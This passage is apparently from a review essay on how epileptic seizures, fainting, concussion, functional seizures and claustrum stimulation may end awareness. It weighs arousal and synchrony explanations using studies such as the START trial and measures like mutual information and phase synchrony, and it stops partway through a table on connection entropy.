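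The timing fits less well after the seizure. Activity in the septal cells returned to normal within 5 seconds, but GABA stayed high in both of their targets for about 30 seconds. Something else must be keeping it high, perhaps inhibitory cells in the nucleus basalis. The drop in glutamate after the seizure may not be real, because a control protein that does not respond to glutamate dimmed in much the same way, probably because blood absorbed some of the light. The control protein did not change during the seizure, so the glutamate readings from that period are more trustworthy.

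This experiment did not switch the septum on or off, so it does not show that the septum caused the changes further along the pathway. Older experiments on rats come closer to showing this. When researchers cut the fornix, the bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to the septum, hippocampal seizures no longer reached the septum, and the slow waves and behavioural changes did not occur. Stimulating the septum in rats that were not having seizures produced slow waves, made the animals stop what they were doing and reduced acetylcholine in the cortex. Together, these results are the best evidence that the septal route can disable the cortex, at least in rodents.

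The brainstem also has cells that release acetylcholine, mostly into the thalamus. In *Decreased cholinergic neuronal firing in a mouse model of temporal lobe seizures*, Liu, Paszkowski and colleagues (2025) recorded ten of these cells one at a time in awake mice. The cells' average firing rate fell from 11.8 to 6.8 spikes a second during seizures. Seventy neighbouring cells that do not release acetylcholine showed no average change, because some sped up while others slowed down, so the seizure does not silence the whole region.

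Mice slow down during these seizures, and cells of this kind fire less when a mouse slows down for any reason. The team therefore compared the seizures with seizure-free moments when the same mice had slowed by a similar amount. Firing fell by 5.0 spikes a second during seizures and by 2.3 at the other moments, but with only ten cells the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the nucleus basalis and the area around it, the team recorded only three acetylcholine cells, all during seizures that had spread to the cortex. One fired more, one fired less and one hardly changed. Nobody has shown in an awake animal that the acetylcholine cells of the nucleus basalis fire less during a purely focal seizure, although recordings from lightly anaesthetised rats suggest that they do.

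### Too much synchrony between distant areas

The best-known evidence for the synchrony explanation is a study by Arthuis, Bartolomei and colleagues (2009) of 12 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy that drugs had not controlled. Electrodes deep in each patient's brain let the researchers compare the temporal lobe with the thalamus and the parietal cortex during seizures.

The Consciousness Seizure Scale measures how much a seizure alters consciousness, from 0 (no alteration) to 9 (complete loss). An epilepsy specialist scores eight criteria, which cover whether the patient responds, shows visual attention, knows that they are having a seizure, behaves sensibly and remembers the seizure afterwards. El Youssef and colleagues treat scores of 0 or 1 as preserved consciousness, 2 to 5 as moderate alteration and 6 to 9 as profound alteration.

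The team measured the relation between two signals with a nonlinear correlation called h²:

h² = 1 − (variance in signal B that signal A cannot predict ÷ total variance in signal B)

The prediction comes from the best-fitting curve of B against A, and the calculation can shift one signal in time to allow for the delay between areas. If the curve leaves a fifth of B's variance unexplained, h² is 0.8. Predicting A from B can give a different value.

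In seizures with impaired consciousness, h² rose within the temporal lobe and between it and the thalamus, the posterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the brain, towards the back) and the parietal cortex. Patients' scores tended to be higher when the thalamus and cortex were more strongly correlated. Arthuis and colleagues suggest that the excess synchrony overloads these areas and stops them from processing new information.

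This seems to conflict with the finding by Schindler's group that overall synchrony stays level or falls in the first half of a focal seizure. However, that analysis compared signals at the same instant across all the electrodes, whereas Arthuis and colleagues chose a few pairs of areas and allowed for delays between their signals. Both results could be right if a seizure increases synchrony between some areas and reduces it between others. Dheer, Pati and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ictal and Post Ictal Impaired Consciousness due to Enhanced Mutual Information* that choosing only a few pairs may have biased the result.

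Dheer's team looked at 23 seizures in 11 patients and included all the channels in the zone where each seizure began, as well as a set of channels that the seizure affected least. In place of h² they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. They sorted every run of three successive voltage readings into one of six shapes, according to which reading was highest and which lowest, then counted how often each pair of shapes occurred together in two channels:

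mutual information = sum over all pairs of shapes of p(x,y) × log[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x) is how often shape x occurs in the first channel, p(y) is how often shape y occurs in the second, and p(x,y) is how often they occur at the same moment. Suppose each shape takes up a sixth of the time. If the channels are unrelated, any pair of shapes should coincide a thirty-sixth of the time, so the fraction in the brackets is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. Any dependence between the channels makes the total positive. For each moment, the team then reduced the values for all pairs of channels to one number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that contains them.

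Mutual information in the zone where the seizures began was higher in the second half of the seizure than in the first for fast rhythms of 12 to 30 cycles a second (p = 0.033) and 30 to 80 cycles a second (p = 0.003). It did not rise significantly for slower rhythms, or at any frequency in the least affected channels. After 18 of the 22 seizures that Dheer and colleagues classed as impairing consciousness, the patient still scored 3 or more on the scale. They conclude that high synchrony outlasts the seizure and impairs consciousness.

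Their own data give reasons to doubt this. Two seizures came from the same patient with the same electrodes. In one, mutual information in the fast rhythms never reached 4, and the patient scored 6 afterwards. In the other, it was nearly always above 4 and climbed as high as 20, but the patient scored only 4, meaning that consciousness was less impaired despite far more synchrony. Dheer and colleagues acknowledge that synchrony and consciousness have no simple relation.

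Seven of the 22 seizures turned into convulsions. The average score after those was 6.7, compared with 4.0 after the other 15, so some of the impairment probably comes from the convulsions. Synchrony also tends to increase towards the end of focal seizures in general, so its increase here may be unrelated to awareness.

The study is a weaker test of Arthuis's claim than it may seem, because it did not include the thalamus or the parietal cortex and it scored consciousness after the seizure instead of during it. It shows that synchrony within the temporal lobe poorly predicts how impaired a patient will be, but links between the thalamus and the parietal cortex could still matter.

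### Stimulating arousal during a seizure

A severe seizure could produce slow waves, synchrony and unresponsiveness separately, so all three would appear together in the recordings even if neither the slow waves nor the synchrony affected awareness. Researchers can learn more by deliberately changing the slow waves or the synchrony while the seizure continues. If the patient then responds, that change or another effect of the intervention must have caused the recovery.

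In lightly anaesthetised rats, using light to activate acetylcholine cells during a seizure brought back a more wakeful pattern of activity in the cortex. Because the rats were anaesthetised, nobody could tell whether they would also have behaved more normally. In *Restoring Conscious Arousal During Focal Limbic Seizures with Deep Brain Stimulation*, Kundishora, Gummadavelli and colleagues (2016) also tried to restore arousal during seizures in animals, but they stimulated the brain through implanted electrodes, a method surgeons already use in people.

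One promising target for stimulation is the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus. According to *The intralaminar thalamus*, these nuclei receive signals from several arousal systems, including the acetylcholine cells of the brainstem and basal forebrain, and have strong two-way connections with the frontal cortex and with association areas further back. Stimulating them might therefore make up for arousal signals that the seizure has cut off.

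Between 2021 and 2025, the START trial tested this at Yale, the Mayo Clinic and Dartmouth in five patients with temporal lobe epilepsy that drugs had not controlled. Surgeons implanted a device that detected seizures and stimulated the hippocampus to try to stop them. It could also stimulate the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus on both sides. *Central Lateral Thalamic and Hippocampal Intracranial EEG Power* (Yadav, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's open-label phase, in which the device stimulated the hippocampus for up to 5 seconds, then the thalamus for 5 minutes at 40 or 125 pulses a second. Meanwhile, a smartwatch automatically tested the patient for about 7 minutes.

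In *Stimulation of the Thalamus for Arousal Restoral in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, Blumenfeld, Yadav and colleagues first tried the thalamic stimulation during ordinary deep sleep. They report that slow EEG activity weakened in all five patients, and two opened their eyes, moved naturally and woke up. All of them went back to sleep when the stimulation stopped. There was no seizure to weaken, so the stimulation must have acted on arousal itself.

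The trial then moved to a blinded phase. Every seizure triggered stimulation of the hippocampus, but the stimulation of the thalamus was randomly either real or a sham, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew which. When Blumenfeld and colleagues gave their interim results, two patients had finished this phase. One did significantly better on tests of responsiveness and memory in 16 seizures with real thalamic stimulation than in 12 with the sham. The other did not improve significantly.

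*Stimulation of the Thalamus for Arousal Restoral in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy (START)*, a 2025 preprint, reports results from five patients. Three were significantly impaired during seizures when only the hippocampus was stimulated. Adding thalamic stimulation significantly improved performance in two of those three, and one of them performed as well as when not having a seizure.

This is the strongest human evidence for the arousal explanation, but it comes from very few people. Thalamic stimulation may also have helped the patients by weakening or shortening their seizures, without directly affecting arousal. The sleep results make a direct effect plausible, but do not prove that it caused the improvement during seizures.

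The Marseille group has stimulated a different part of the thalamus, the medial pulvinar, to try to break up excess synchrony. In *Modulation of neural complexity and consciousness in temporal lobe seizures*, Bratu, El Youssef and colleagues (2025) analysed seizures that doctors had set off in eight patients by stimulating the hippocampus. At least four hours later, the doctors set off another seizure in the same way and added about 6 seconds of pulvinar stimulation at 130 pulses a second. Consciousness scores were better with pulvinar stimulation in 5 of 11 pairs of seizures, the same in 5 and one point worse in 1. Brain signals also stayed more complex when scores improved.

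The individual scores give more mixed evidence than the totals. In four of the five unchanged pairs, the patient had scored 0 without pulvinar stimulation, so the score could not improve. Scores improved in five of the seven pairs where they could, but two of those five improvements come from one patient and share the same comparison seizure. The largest improvement, from 9 to 0, comes from comparing a 32-second seizure with a 113-second one that doctors had set off with twice the current. When they used the lower current in that patient without stimulating the pulvinar, the score was also 0. The seizures with pulvinar stimulation always came second, so the order of the sessions may also have affected the scores.

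An earlier study found that pulvinar stimulation reduced synchrony, especially in patients whose awareness improved, as the synchrony explanation predicts. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers had assigned the stimulation at random, as they did in START, and had matched the current's strength in every pair.

### Whether both explanations can hold

The two explanations are compatible. A seizure could suppress the arousal systems and also synchronize the thalamus and parietal cortex, and either effect might make the other worse. A cortex short of acetylcholine tends to alternate between bursts and pauses, and if many areas do this together, their signals will be more closely correlated. Some of the measured synchrony could therefore result from lost arousal.

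Synchrony is unlikely to account for all of the loss of awareness. The Marseille group relates changes in consciousness mainly to synchrony in fast rhythms, whereas the sleep-like waves repeat only once or twice a second. Dheer and colleagues found no significant increase in synchrony at the slowest frequencies in the temporal lobe, which they take to mean that the slow waves elsewhere in the cortex do not spread from there. Not finding an increase is weak evidence, but it fits the Yale group's view that the slow waves have a separate cause.

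The stimulation experiments do not yet distinguish between the explanations either. Rapid stimulation of the thalamus could wake the cortex, break up a shared rhythm, or both. Researchers would need to record slow waves and long-distance synchrony in the same patients while stimulation restores their responses. If responses returned as the slow waves faded but synchrony stayed high, excess synchrony could not have caused the loss of awareness. The arousal explanation would be weakened if responses returned as synchrony fell but the slow waves continued.

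The evidence for network inhibition is stronger at present, mainly because experiments in rats have both interrupted the proposed route and activated it without a seizure. This evidence gives less support to the strong version of the coordination claim, because it favours the rival view that the extra requirement for awareness is arousal. A defender of coordination can answer that arousal matters because it allows cortical areas to keep distinct patterns and influence one another. Both views predict that stimulating an arousal system will help, so the success of such stimulation favours neither.

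### Gloor's objection

The neurologist Pierre Gloor argued in 1986 that "loss of consciousness" was a poor description of what happens in many seizures. Like the League in its guidance, he warned that a failure to understand speech or to remember the seizure can be mistaken for unconsciousness. He said the same of inattention, since a patient absorbed in a vivid hallucination may not attend to the doctor. He thought doctors would learn more by asking which abilities a seizure had removed.

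The objection is especially serious for temporal lobe seizures, because the temporal lobes are involved in both language and memory. *Seminars in epileptology* also describes a 38-year-old man who, during his seizures, has trouble understanding other people and can speak only in simple sentences. His doctors recorded his consciousness as preserved. With a slightly worse seizure or a less careful examination, they could easily have recorded it as impaired. Cavanna and Ali (2011), in *Epilepsy*, conclude that focal seizures disturb consciousness more selectively than generalised ones, which leave a person with little responsiveness or experience.

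Researchers have responded by testing several abilities during the seizure. At the Alabama hospital where Dheer's patients stayed, nurses ask for the patient's name, the place and the date, check whether the patient's eyes follow a pen, and ask the patient to lift an arm, read from a board and describe what they feel. A patient who has lost only language should still follow the pen. The watch in the START trial also gives verbal and non-verbal tests, and it starts automatically, so testing does not depend on a nurse reaching the bed in time.

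Combining such tests into one score can bring the problem back. Two of the eight criteria on the Consciousness Seizure Scale concern amnesia, so a patient who was fully alert but forgot the seizure could score 2, which El Youssef and colleagues count as moderate alteration. Dheer and colleagues avoid this mistake by requiring a score of at least 3. START also uses a cutoff. Yadav and colleagues class a seizure as impaired if the patient averages 2.1 or less out of 3 on the first three tests. The average score during seizures in the interim results was 2.19, so many seizures may fall close to the cutoff. For those, the label is less informative than the individual test results.

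The recordings also partly address Gloor's objection. If a patient had lost only language or memory, we would have little reason to expect slow waves across the frontal and parietal cortex on both sides. The mice did not need language to lick at a sound, and they had to respond within a second, so forgetting the seizure afterwards could not explain their failures. Inattention or a loss of interest in water still could. Sleep-like activity in the cortex makes unawareness more likely but does not guarantee it, because people sometimes wake from deep sleep and report a dream.

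Patients can also describe their own seizures, either in a questionnaire such as the Ictal Consciousness Inventory or in an electronic diary, as the START patients did. Across 197 seizures, the START patients reported impaired awareness in 52%, an impaired ability to respond in 55% and impaired recall in 62%. In at least a tenth of the seizures, therefore, patients reported impaired recall but not impaired awareness, which is the kind of case Gloor had in mind. But a patient with gaps in memory cannot reliably judge whether they were aware during those gaps.

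## Overwhelming stimulation: the routes by which it might end awareness

People sometimes pass out after a fright, a sharp pain or flashing light, usually because the stimulus has set off a faint or an epileptic seizure. Overload would be a separate cause only if stimulation could end awareness in a brain with a normal blood supply and no epileptic discharge. No well-documented case shows noise, light, touch or pain doing this directly.

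### Distress, missed stimuli and loss of awareness

People use "overload" for distress, for failing to notice something, and for losing awareness altogether. Only the last would be comparable to a faint or a seizure.

Autistic people often use the word "overload" for distress. *In Our Own Words* (MacLennan, O'Brien and Tavassoli, 2021) reports that up to 94% of autistic adults may react differently from other people to sensory input, and that those who react strongly may find it painful or overwhelming. Some then have what they call a shutdown. *Are autistic people disadvantaged by the criminal justice system?* describes people in this state as silent and stiff, and sometimes unable to communicate, move or respond. An observer could easily mistake this for an absence seizure.

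But people who have had a shutdown can often describe how it felt. *Shutdowns Are Like You're Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death* asked autistic adults what they felt during a shutdown and what someone watching would have seen. The title compares a shutdown to the error screen of a crashed computer. Someone who remembers feeling stuck was aware for at least part of the shutdown. *What I Wish You Knew* (Phung, Penner and colleagues, 2021) also interviewed eight autistic children and young people about shutdowns. Such interviews cannot rule out short gaps in awareness, because nobody tested the person at the time. Still, they give no reason to think that a shutdown normally ends awareness, and it would be a mistake to assume that someone in a shutdown cannot hear what others are saying.

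According to perceptual load theory, people can fail to notice something because perception has a limited capacity and a demanding task leaves little of it for anything else. Macdonald and Lavie (2011), in *Visual perceptual load induces inattentional deafness*, asked people to judge a cross on a screen. The easy version of the task was to judge the colour of its lines, and the hard version was to judge a small difference in their length. On the last trial, a brief tone sounded as the cross appeared. In the hard version, 79% of people failed to notice the tone, significantly more than in the easy one. They were still aware of the cross, so the load changed what they experienced but did not end their awareness.

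The nearest thing to a direct test of intense stimulation comes from laboratories that flash bright lights at volunteers' closed eyes. Schwartzman, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings*, collected safety records from four such laboratories, which had run 24 studies with sessions of up to 25 minutes. There were about 1,070 participants, some of whom may have taken part more than once. The laboratories reported 20 events that interrupted or changed a session, but no seizures or faints. Flashing light of this kind usually adds to experience, making people see moving shapes and colours, and occasionally faces or whole scenes.

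The laboratories excluded anyone with a history of epilepsy, so their records are a poor guide to the risk flicker poses to the public, but a fairer test of its effects on people who are not prone to seizures. Two companies that sell strobe products also reported 14 medically important or otherwise notable events in about 4.2 million sessions, but they relied on users to report problems and probably missed some. Neither set of records covers stimulation too extreme for any volunteer to accept.

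### Flicker, stripes and noise that trigger seizures

In 1997 an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pocket Monsters* (Pokémon) showed red and blue light alternating about 12 times a second, for 4 seconds according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* and 6 seconds according to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*. Fisher, Harding and colleagues (2005) report that 685 children visited a hospital afterwards. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* counts all 685 as having had seizures, which is probably too many, because some viewers had other symptoms. Of the seizures doctors identified, 76% were the person's first, and most were tonic-clonic.

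A few seconds of television therefore made many children unconscious by starting convulsions in a susceptible minority. Flashes, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to 1 in 4,000 people, according to *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022). Even in these people, flicker does not always end awareness. It may produce an epileptic pattern on the EEG with no visible seizure, or make the body jerk while the person stays conscious.

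The risk of a seizure depends on both the amount of visual stimulation and its pattern. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* explains that the risk from striped patterns rises in proportion to the area of visual cortex they stimulate, and covering one eye helps to prevent seizures. The most dangerous flashes come 15 to 20 times a second, and the most dangerous stripes are evenly spaced, with about three light-dark pairs in each degree of the visual field. (A little finger at arm's length covers roughly one degree.) In 1953 doctors described a boy who had seizures when he looked at striped curtains or his father's tie. A tie is not an overwhelming sight, so it seems more likely that regular stripes and flashes trigger seizures by making large numbers of visual neurons fire in step, which a more varied scene would not do.

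Some researchers think that gamma waves in the visual cortex help to start these seizures. The high-contrast stripes that produce strong gamma waves also tend to provoke epileptic discharges. *The gamma response to colour hue in humans* describes a similar match for colour. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, flicker between red and blue or red and green can trigger many more discharges than flicker between blue and green, and the gamma response seems to depend on colour in much the same way. People with the condition also tend to have stronger gamma responses to stripes.

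A healthy brain may limit this response. Gamma waves normally weaken when large, high-contrast stripes move faster, and *Visual gamma oscillations predict sensory sensitivity in females* suggests that this protects the brain from strong stimulation. The researchers had earlier found no such weakening in one patient with epilepsy. But *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* warns that the gamma waves produced by a dangerous pattern might instead help to hold a seizure back. The match between the patterns that produce gamma waves and those that trigger seizures fits both ideas, and one patient is too little evidence to choose between them.

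Sound rarely triggers seizures in people. The 2022 review by Fisher and colleagues mentions one patient whose seizures began with loud noises and who did very well after surgeons removed a small area of cortex in and around the insula. Researchers have studied sound-triggered seizures mostly in rodents. Some strains of mice and rats inherit a tendency to run wildly and then convulse when they hear a very loud noise, often above 100 decibels. The discharge starts in the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, and at first may barely involve the cortex. These animals are the clearest example of loudness itself causing a collapse, but most rodents hear the same noise without a seizure. In the susceptible animals, as in the children who watched the cartoon, an ordinary sensory signal can start an epileptic discharge.

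### Fainting from pain, fear or the sight of blood

Pain, fear and the sight of blood can all make someone faint, and the trigger does not have to be intense. Van Dijk and colleagues list unpleasant thoughts among the triggers, and people can faint at the sight of a small needle or a drop of someone else's blood, which provide very little sensory input. The meaning of the sight matters more than how strongly it stimulates the eyes, so "overload" describes these faints poorly.

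Researchers know much less about emotional faints than about those they provoke on a tilt table. Van Dijk and colleagues warn that the tilt-table findings may not apply to emotional faints. Nobody has worked out how much of the fall in blood pressure comes from the heart and how much from the blood vessels.

A bump or a fright can make a toddler turn pale and go limp. Doctors call this a pallid breath-holding spell, but the name is misleading because the problem is the child's heart, not breathing. The heart slows or stops, apparently without the fall in blood pressure that comes first when adults faint on a tilt table. Massaging an artery in the neck can also make some people faint before blood has had time to pool in the lower body. A sudden fright might likewise act mainly through the heart.

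Even then, awareness would end because the brain had lost its blood supply. An emotional faint would be evidence of direct overload only if the person lost awareness while blood was still reaching the brain normally. Researchers could look for this by recording blood pressure, blood flow in the brain and EEG in people who regularly faint at needles. The experiments on fainting mice did not show such a faint.

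### Concussion as a sensory event

A blow to the head can cause unconsciousness instantly. Most researchers assume that the force disrupts the brain directly, but 70 to 75% of people with a mild brain injury have no damage that doctors can find by examination, scan or chemical test. Krieger, Shepard and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Sensory driven neurophysiological mechanisms of concussion*. They point out that a blow to the head always comes with a burst of sensory signals: a loud sound, pain from the face or scalp, strong signals from the balance organs, and often the sight of something approaching fast.

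All of these signals converge on the brainstem and midbrain. The researchers conjecture that the signals together overwhelm the inhibition that keeps neighbouring groups of cells separate, so the groups excite or inhibit one another when they should not. The researchers call this "incoherent crosstalk". It differs from a loss of coordination between areas of the cortex because it begins with too much influence between groups of brainstem cells.

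The crosstalk could end awareness in three ways:

- It could activate the left vagus nerve, which would slow or stop the heart.
- It could disturb a small area on the left of the pons, part of the brainstem, where damage is associated with coma.
- It could disturb the brainstem's arousal system.

Krieger and colleagues think the vagus nerve alone might explain unconsciousness that lasts less than 90 seconds. If so, many concussions would involve a faint.

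A typical knockout happens too quickly for the vagus nerve to cause it by stopping the heart, which takes about 8 seconds to end awareness. *How Can a Punch Knock You Out?* (Hånell and Rostami, 2020) concludes from videos of boxing matches that a boxer is usually unconscious before a second punch can land. The vagus nerve might still prolong a knockout. Only the effects on the pons and the arousal system would be fast enough to cause one, and only they would make sensory overload a separate way of losing awareness.

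This mechanism remains a conjecture because nobody has recorded crosstalk in the brainstem of a concussed person. The supporting evidence comes from surgery, where stimulating or handling a nerve in the face, throat, arm or leg sometimes slows or stops the patient's heart. The drug atropine prevents this. Strong signals in a sensory nerve can therefore affect the heart, but an ordinary reflex could explain that without any breakdown of inhibition.

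Hånell and Rostami review several rival accounts and consider none of them fully verified.

| Account | What the blow does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Convulsive | Makes neurons fire uncontrollably, as in a tonic-clonic seizure | Convulsions seem to be rare in boxing knockouts |
| Vascular | Briefly reduces blood flow to the brain | The brain's energy reserves last a few seconds, but knockouts are almost instant |
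| Reticular | Disrupts nerve fibres in the brainstem's arousal system | Computer models show more strain in the cortex than lower in the brain |
| Ion channels | Stretches neurons, opening channels that make them harder to fire | The stretch is over almost at once, but unconsciousness can last minutes |
| Membrane pores | Stretches neurons until tiny holes open in their membranes | The evidence is indirect, and nobody has seen the holes form |

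Hånell and Rostami find the pore account especially promising because similar holes made by electric currents close within seconds to minutes, about as long as a knockout lasts. Holes a few millionths of a millimetre across would not appear on a brain scan, so a normal scan is weak evidence that the blow left the neurons unharmed. This weakens one of the main reasons for proposing a sensory cause.

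Pacheco, Hines-Lanham and colleagues (2019), in *Spreading Depolarizations Occur in Mild Traumatic Brain Injuries*, link behaviour after a mild head injury to waves in which neurons lose their normal voltage and then stop firing. These waves could explain some of the later confusion, but at only a few millimetres a minute they are too slow to explain an instant collapse.

The effect of a punch's direction also seems to be evidence for a mechanical cause. A hook to the side of the jaw, which twists the head, knocks boxers out far more often than a straight punch to the face, although a straight punch can also be loud and painful. Krieger and colleagues could answer that a twist produces much stronger signals from the balance organs. This is possible, but twisting also stretches the brain, which is enough to explain the difference.

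The best experimental support for a sensory cause comes from tadpoles. Li, Zhu and Ritson (2017), in *Mechanosensory Stimulation Evokes Acute Concussion-Like Behavior by Activating GIRKs*, noticed that two-day-old tadpoles stop swimming about a third of a second after hitting the wall of a dish. They got the same result by tapping the head or stimulating its skin with small electric pulses, without hitting the brain. Signals from the skin activated cells that release acetylcholine, which opened potassium channels in the neurons that drive swimming. This made those neurons harder to fire, sometimes for minutes.

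A sensory signal from the head can therefore stop a tadpole from swimming. But it does so by activating an orderly inhibitory pathway, whereas Krieger and colleagues propose that inhibition fails. The result also does not show that a person would lose awareness, because the experiment measured the control of movement in an animal with only about 4,000 neurons.

Krieger and colleagues propose several tests of their theory. In one, American football linemen would wear heart-rate and head-movement sensors. Each player has 20 or more collisions in a game, so researchers could check whether the heart regularly slows just after a hard one. Other tests would measure the timing of blinks, swallowing and eye movements while patients recover from concussion, or check whether mild electrical stimulation of the face slows the heart.

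These tests would reveal more about reflexes than about awareness. If a player's heart slowed after a collision but the player stayed conscious, the cause of knockouts would still be unclear. The team accepts that no single negative result could refute the theory, because crosstalk might be rare. Yet the team would count positive results in even a modest share of people as support. A stronger test would check a prediction that the mechanical accounts don't make, such as unconsciousness after an intense sensory burst with almost no head movement.

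### Functional seizures

A functional seizure, also called a dissociative seizure, resembles an epileptic one but happens without epileptic activity in the brain. The person is not pretending. Episodes often follow strong emotion, and some patients say they felt overwhelmed beforehand. Neither an epileptic discharge nor a lack of blood to the brain explains these episodes, so they are a better candidate for loss of awareness through overload than fainting or seizures triggered by flicker.

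*Functional/dissociative seizures in a single women’s rehabilitation center in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia* (Alemu, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026) describes six women aged 18 to 24 with suspected functional seizures. Their histories included sexual abuse, abandonment by parents and homelessness. Emotional events or conflicts with other people tended to set off the episodes. The team uses a model in which fear or distress becomes too strong for the brain to control and comes out as involuntary movement. Dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings, may then disrupt awareness.

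Some of the women stayed aware during episodes or drifted in and out of awareness, and some remembered little afterwards. Experience in this state may therefore be narrowed or interrupted without being lost completely. Poor recall does not show that the women had lost awareness, for the same reasons as in epilepsy. The centre had no EEG, so the doctors could not rule out epilepsy, and the formal diagnosis was only "possible".

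Better documentation might show that some patients lose all awareness for a time. Researchers would have to record the EEG and test the patient during the episode, including with tests that do not depend on speech. Even a clear result would concern only emotional distress in people with a particular disorder, so it would not show that noise or light can overwhelm a healthy brain.

### Electrical stimulation near the claustrum

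Surgeons can stimulate the brain without going through the senses. One target is the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the insula with connections to most of the cortex. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that it helps combine separate perceptions into a single experience.

*Electrical stimulation of a small brain area reversibly disrupts consciousness* (Koubeissi, 2014) describes a 54-year-old woman who had electrodes in her brain because of severe epilepsy. When doctors stimulated one electrode between the left claustrum and the insula, she stopped what she was doing and no longer responded. *The Claustrum in Relation to Seizures and Electrical Stimulation* (Kurada, Bayat and colleagues, 2019) reports that the current was 14 milliamps, at 50 pulses a second for 3 to 10 seconds, and that she stared blankly and stopped reading aloud. When the current stopped, she carried on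 from the same sentence and remembered nothing of the interruption, including words the doctors had given her.

The doctors got the same result the next day. Weaker currents had no such effect, and neither did stimulation through other electrodes within 5 millimetres. The EEG showed no epileptic discharge. During the stimulations that made her unresponsive, signals in the frontal and parietal cortex became more closely correlated, as measured by h², which Arthuis and colleagues also used in temporal lobe seizures. This is the closest recorded case to a loss of awareness from added activity alone, and it fits the idea that excessive synchrony can cause such a loss.

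Later studies did not reproduce the effect. Bickel and Parvizi (2019), in *Electrical stimulation of the human claustrum*, stimulated the claustrum in five patients, sometimes on both sides at once. None of them lost awareness, but they reported sensations such as pressure in the mouth or hot flushes. Surgeons have also removed the claustrum on one side while treating brain tumours, without causing lasting problems in thinking or movement.

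The two stimulation studies differed, so the later one does not prove the earlier observation wrong. *Human lesions and animal studies link the claustrum to perception* points out that the 2014 electrode was near the claustrum but not inside it, and that the woman had already lost part of her temporal lobe to surgery. The 2014 current was also stronger and lasted longer than the current in the later study. It may have activated so many fibres to the cortex that it inhibited large parts of the cortex, in which case she lost awareness because cortical activity fell.

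Koubeissi's group later found that rats did worse on an attention task as the current applied to the claustrum increased, while stimulating nearby areas had no significant effect. Poor attention is a much smaller impairment than loss of awareness. Kurada and colleagues concluded that the evidence was still too weak to support a solid theory of what the claustrum does. Watson, Meletti and colleagues (2024), in *Is there room in epilepsy for the claustrum?*, think it may influence the systems that turn consciousness on and off but does not do this itself.

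The START trial used rapid pulses in the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus to restore responsiveness. *Thalamus and consciousness* describes an experiment on an awake primate in which stimulating the same nucleus caused lapses resembling absence seizures, but only at certain frequencies. In another animal experiment, fast stimulation there increased arousal and slow stimulation stopped behaviour. Since stimulating the same cells can have opposite effects, the timing of the added activity must matter as well as the amount. This fits both the coordination account and the view that only some frequencies engage the arousal system.

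None of these experiments reproduces the effect of a loud noise or a bright light. An electrode makes the cells and fibres around it fire together, including many that no single sight or sound would activate at once. Ordinary sensory signals pass through several stages of processing, and the brain can weaken them at each one.

### How much of the overload case stands on its own

Almost all the evidence that sensory overload ends awareness comes from cases of fainting or epileptic seizures. The cartoon and the noise-sensitive rodents are evidence about seizures, and people who collapse at the sight of blood are evidence about fainting. Sensory overload should therefore count for less than those two conditions in an argument about what awareness requires.

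Functional seizures are the most promising candidate in people, because they are common enough to study and do not require a blow or an implanted electrode. For concussion, the mechanical explanations are currently more convincing. The woman in the 2014 study may have lost awareness without a seizure, but one patient cannot establish a general mechanism, and her case involved electric current.

Convincing evidence that overload can end awareness directly would have to include recordings made while it happened. Under intense stimulation, the person would have to stop responding to several kinds of test and later remember nothing of that period, while the recordings showed normal blood flow and no epileptic discharge. Until someone records such a case, it is reasonable to assume that a person overwhelmed by noise, light or pain is still aware of it.

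## Measuring coordination: synchrony, entropy and complexity

People can lose awareness in a seizure when distant brain areas are in step or out of step, so synchrony alone cannot show whether the areas are coordinated. A good measure of coordination would be low if the brain were silent, if every area repeated the same rhythm, or if the areas were active but did not influence one another. It would be high only if the areas kept distinct patterns and affected each other.

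Most measures applied to seizures give their highest scores to random signals, which have no coordination. A better method is to stimulate the brain and measure how varied its response is, but this takes several minutes, and most seizures and faints are over by then.

### Phase synchrony

The phase of a rhythm is its position within the current cycle, written as an angle. If a peak is at 0 degrees, the next trough is at 180. To compare two brain signals, researchers filter each one down to a narrow band of frequencies and track how the two phases differ from moment to moment. Guevara Erra, Mateos and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a statistical mechanics of consciousness*, measured the steadiness of this difference over one-second windows:

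R = |⟨e^(iΔθ)⟩|

Here Δθ is the difference between the two phases at one moment, and i is the square root of −1. The term e^(iΔθ) works like an arrow of length 1 pointing at angle Δθ. The angle brackets denote the average of all the arrows in the window, and the vertical bars denote its length. If Δθ never changes, every arrow points the same way and R is 1. If Δθ is 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees equally often, the arrows cancel and R is 0. If Δθ is 0 degrees half the time and 90 degrees the other half, R is about 0.71.

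Two signals can have an R of 1 even if one always lags a quarter of a cycle behind the other. A high R also does not mean that either area influences the other, because a third area, such as the thalamus, might be driving both.

Typical values also depend on the equipment. In awake people, the average was about 0.25 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It was 0.43 with electrodes inside the skull and 0.46 with electrodes on the scalp. A value of 0.4 therefore means little until researchers compare it with the same person's value in another state.

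### Counting the possible connections

Guevara Erra and colleagues reasoned that a conscious brain should be able to connect its areas in many different ways. They treated two channels as "connected" if their R was above a threshold, then calculated how many different networks could have that number of connections. With n channels, the number of pairs is

N = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

If p of those pairs are connected, the number of possible arrangements is

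C = N! ÷ (p! × (N − p)!)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every whole number below it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. The entropy S is the natural logarithm of C:

S = ln C

This is the standard formula for entropy when every arrangement is equally likely. With ten channels there are 45 pairs, which gives these results:

| Connected pairs (p) | Possible arrangements (C) | Entropy (S) |
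|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
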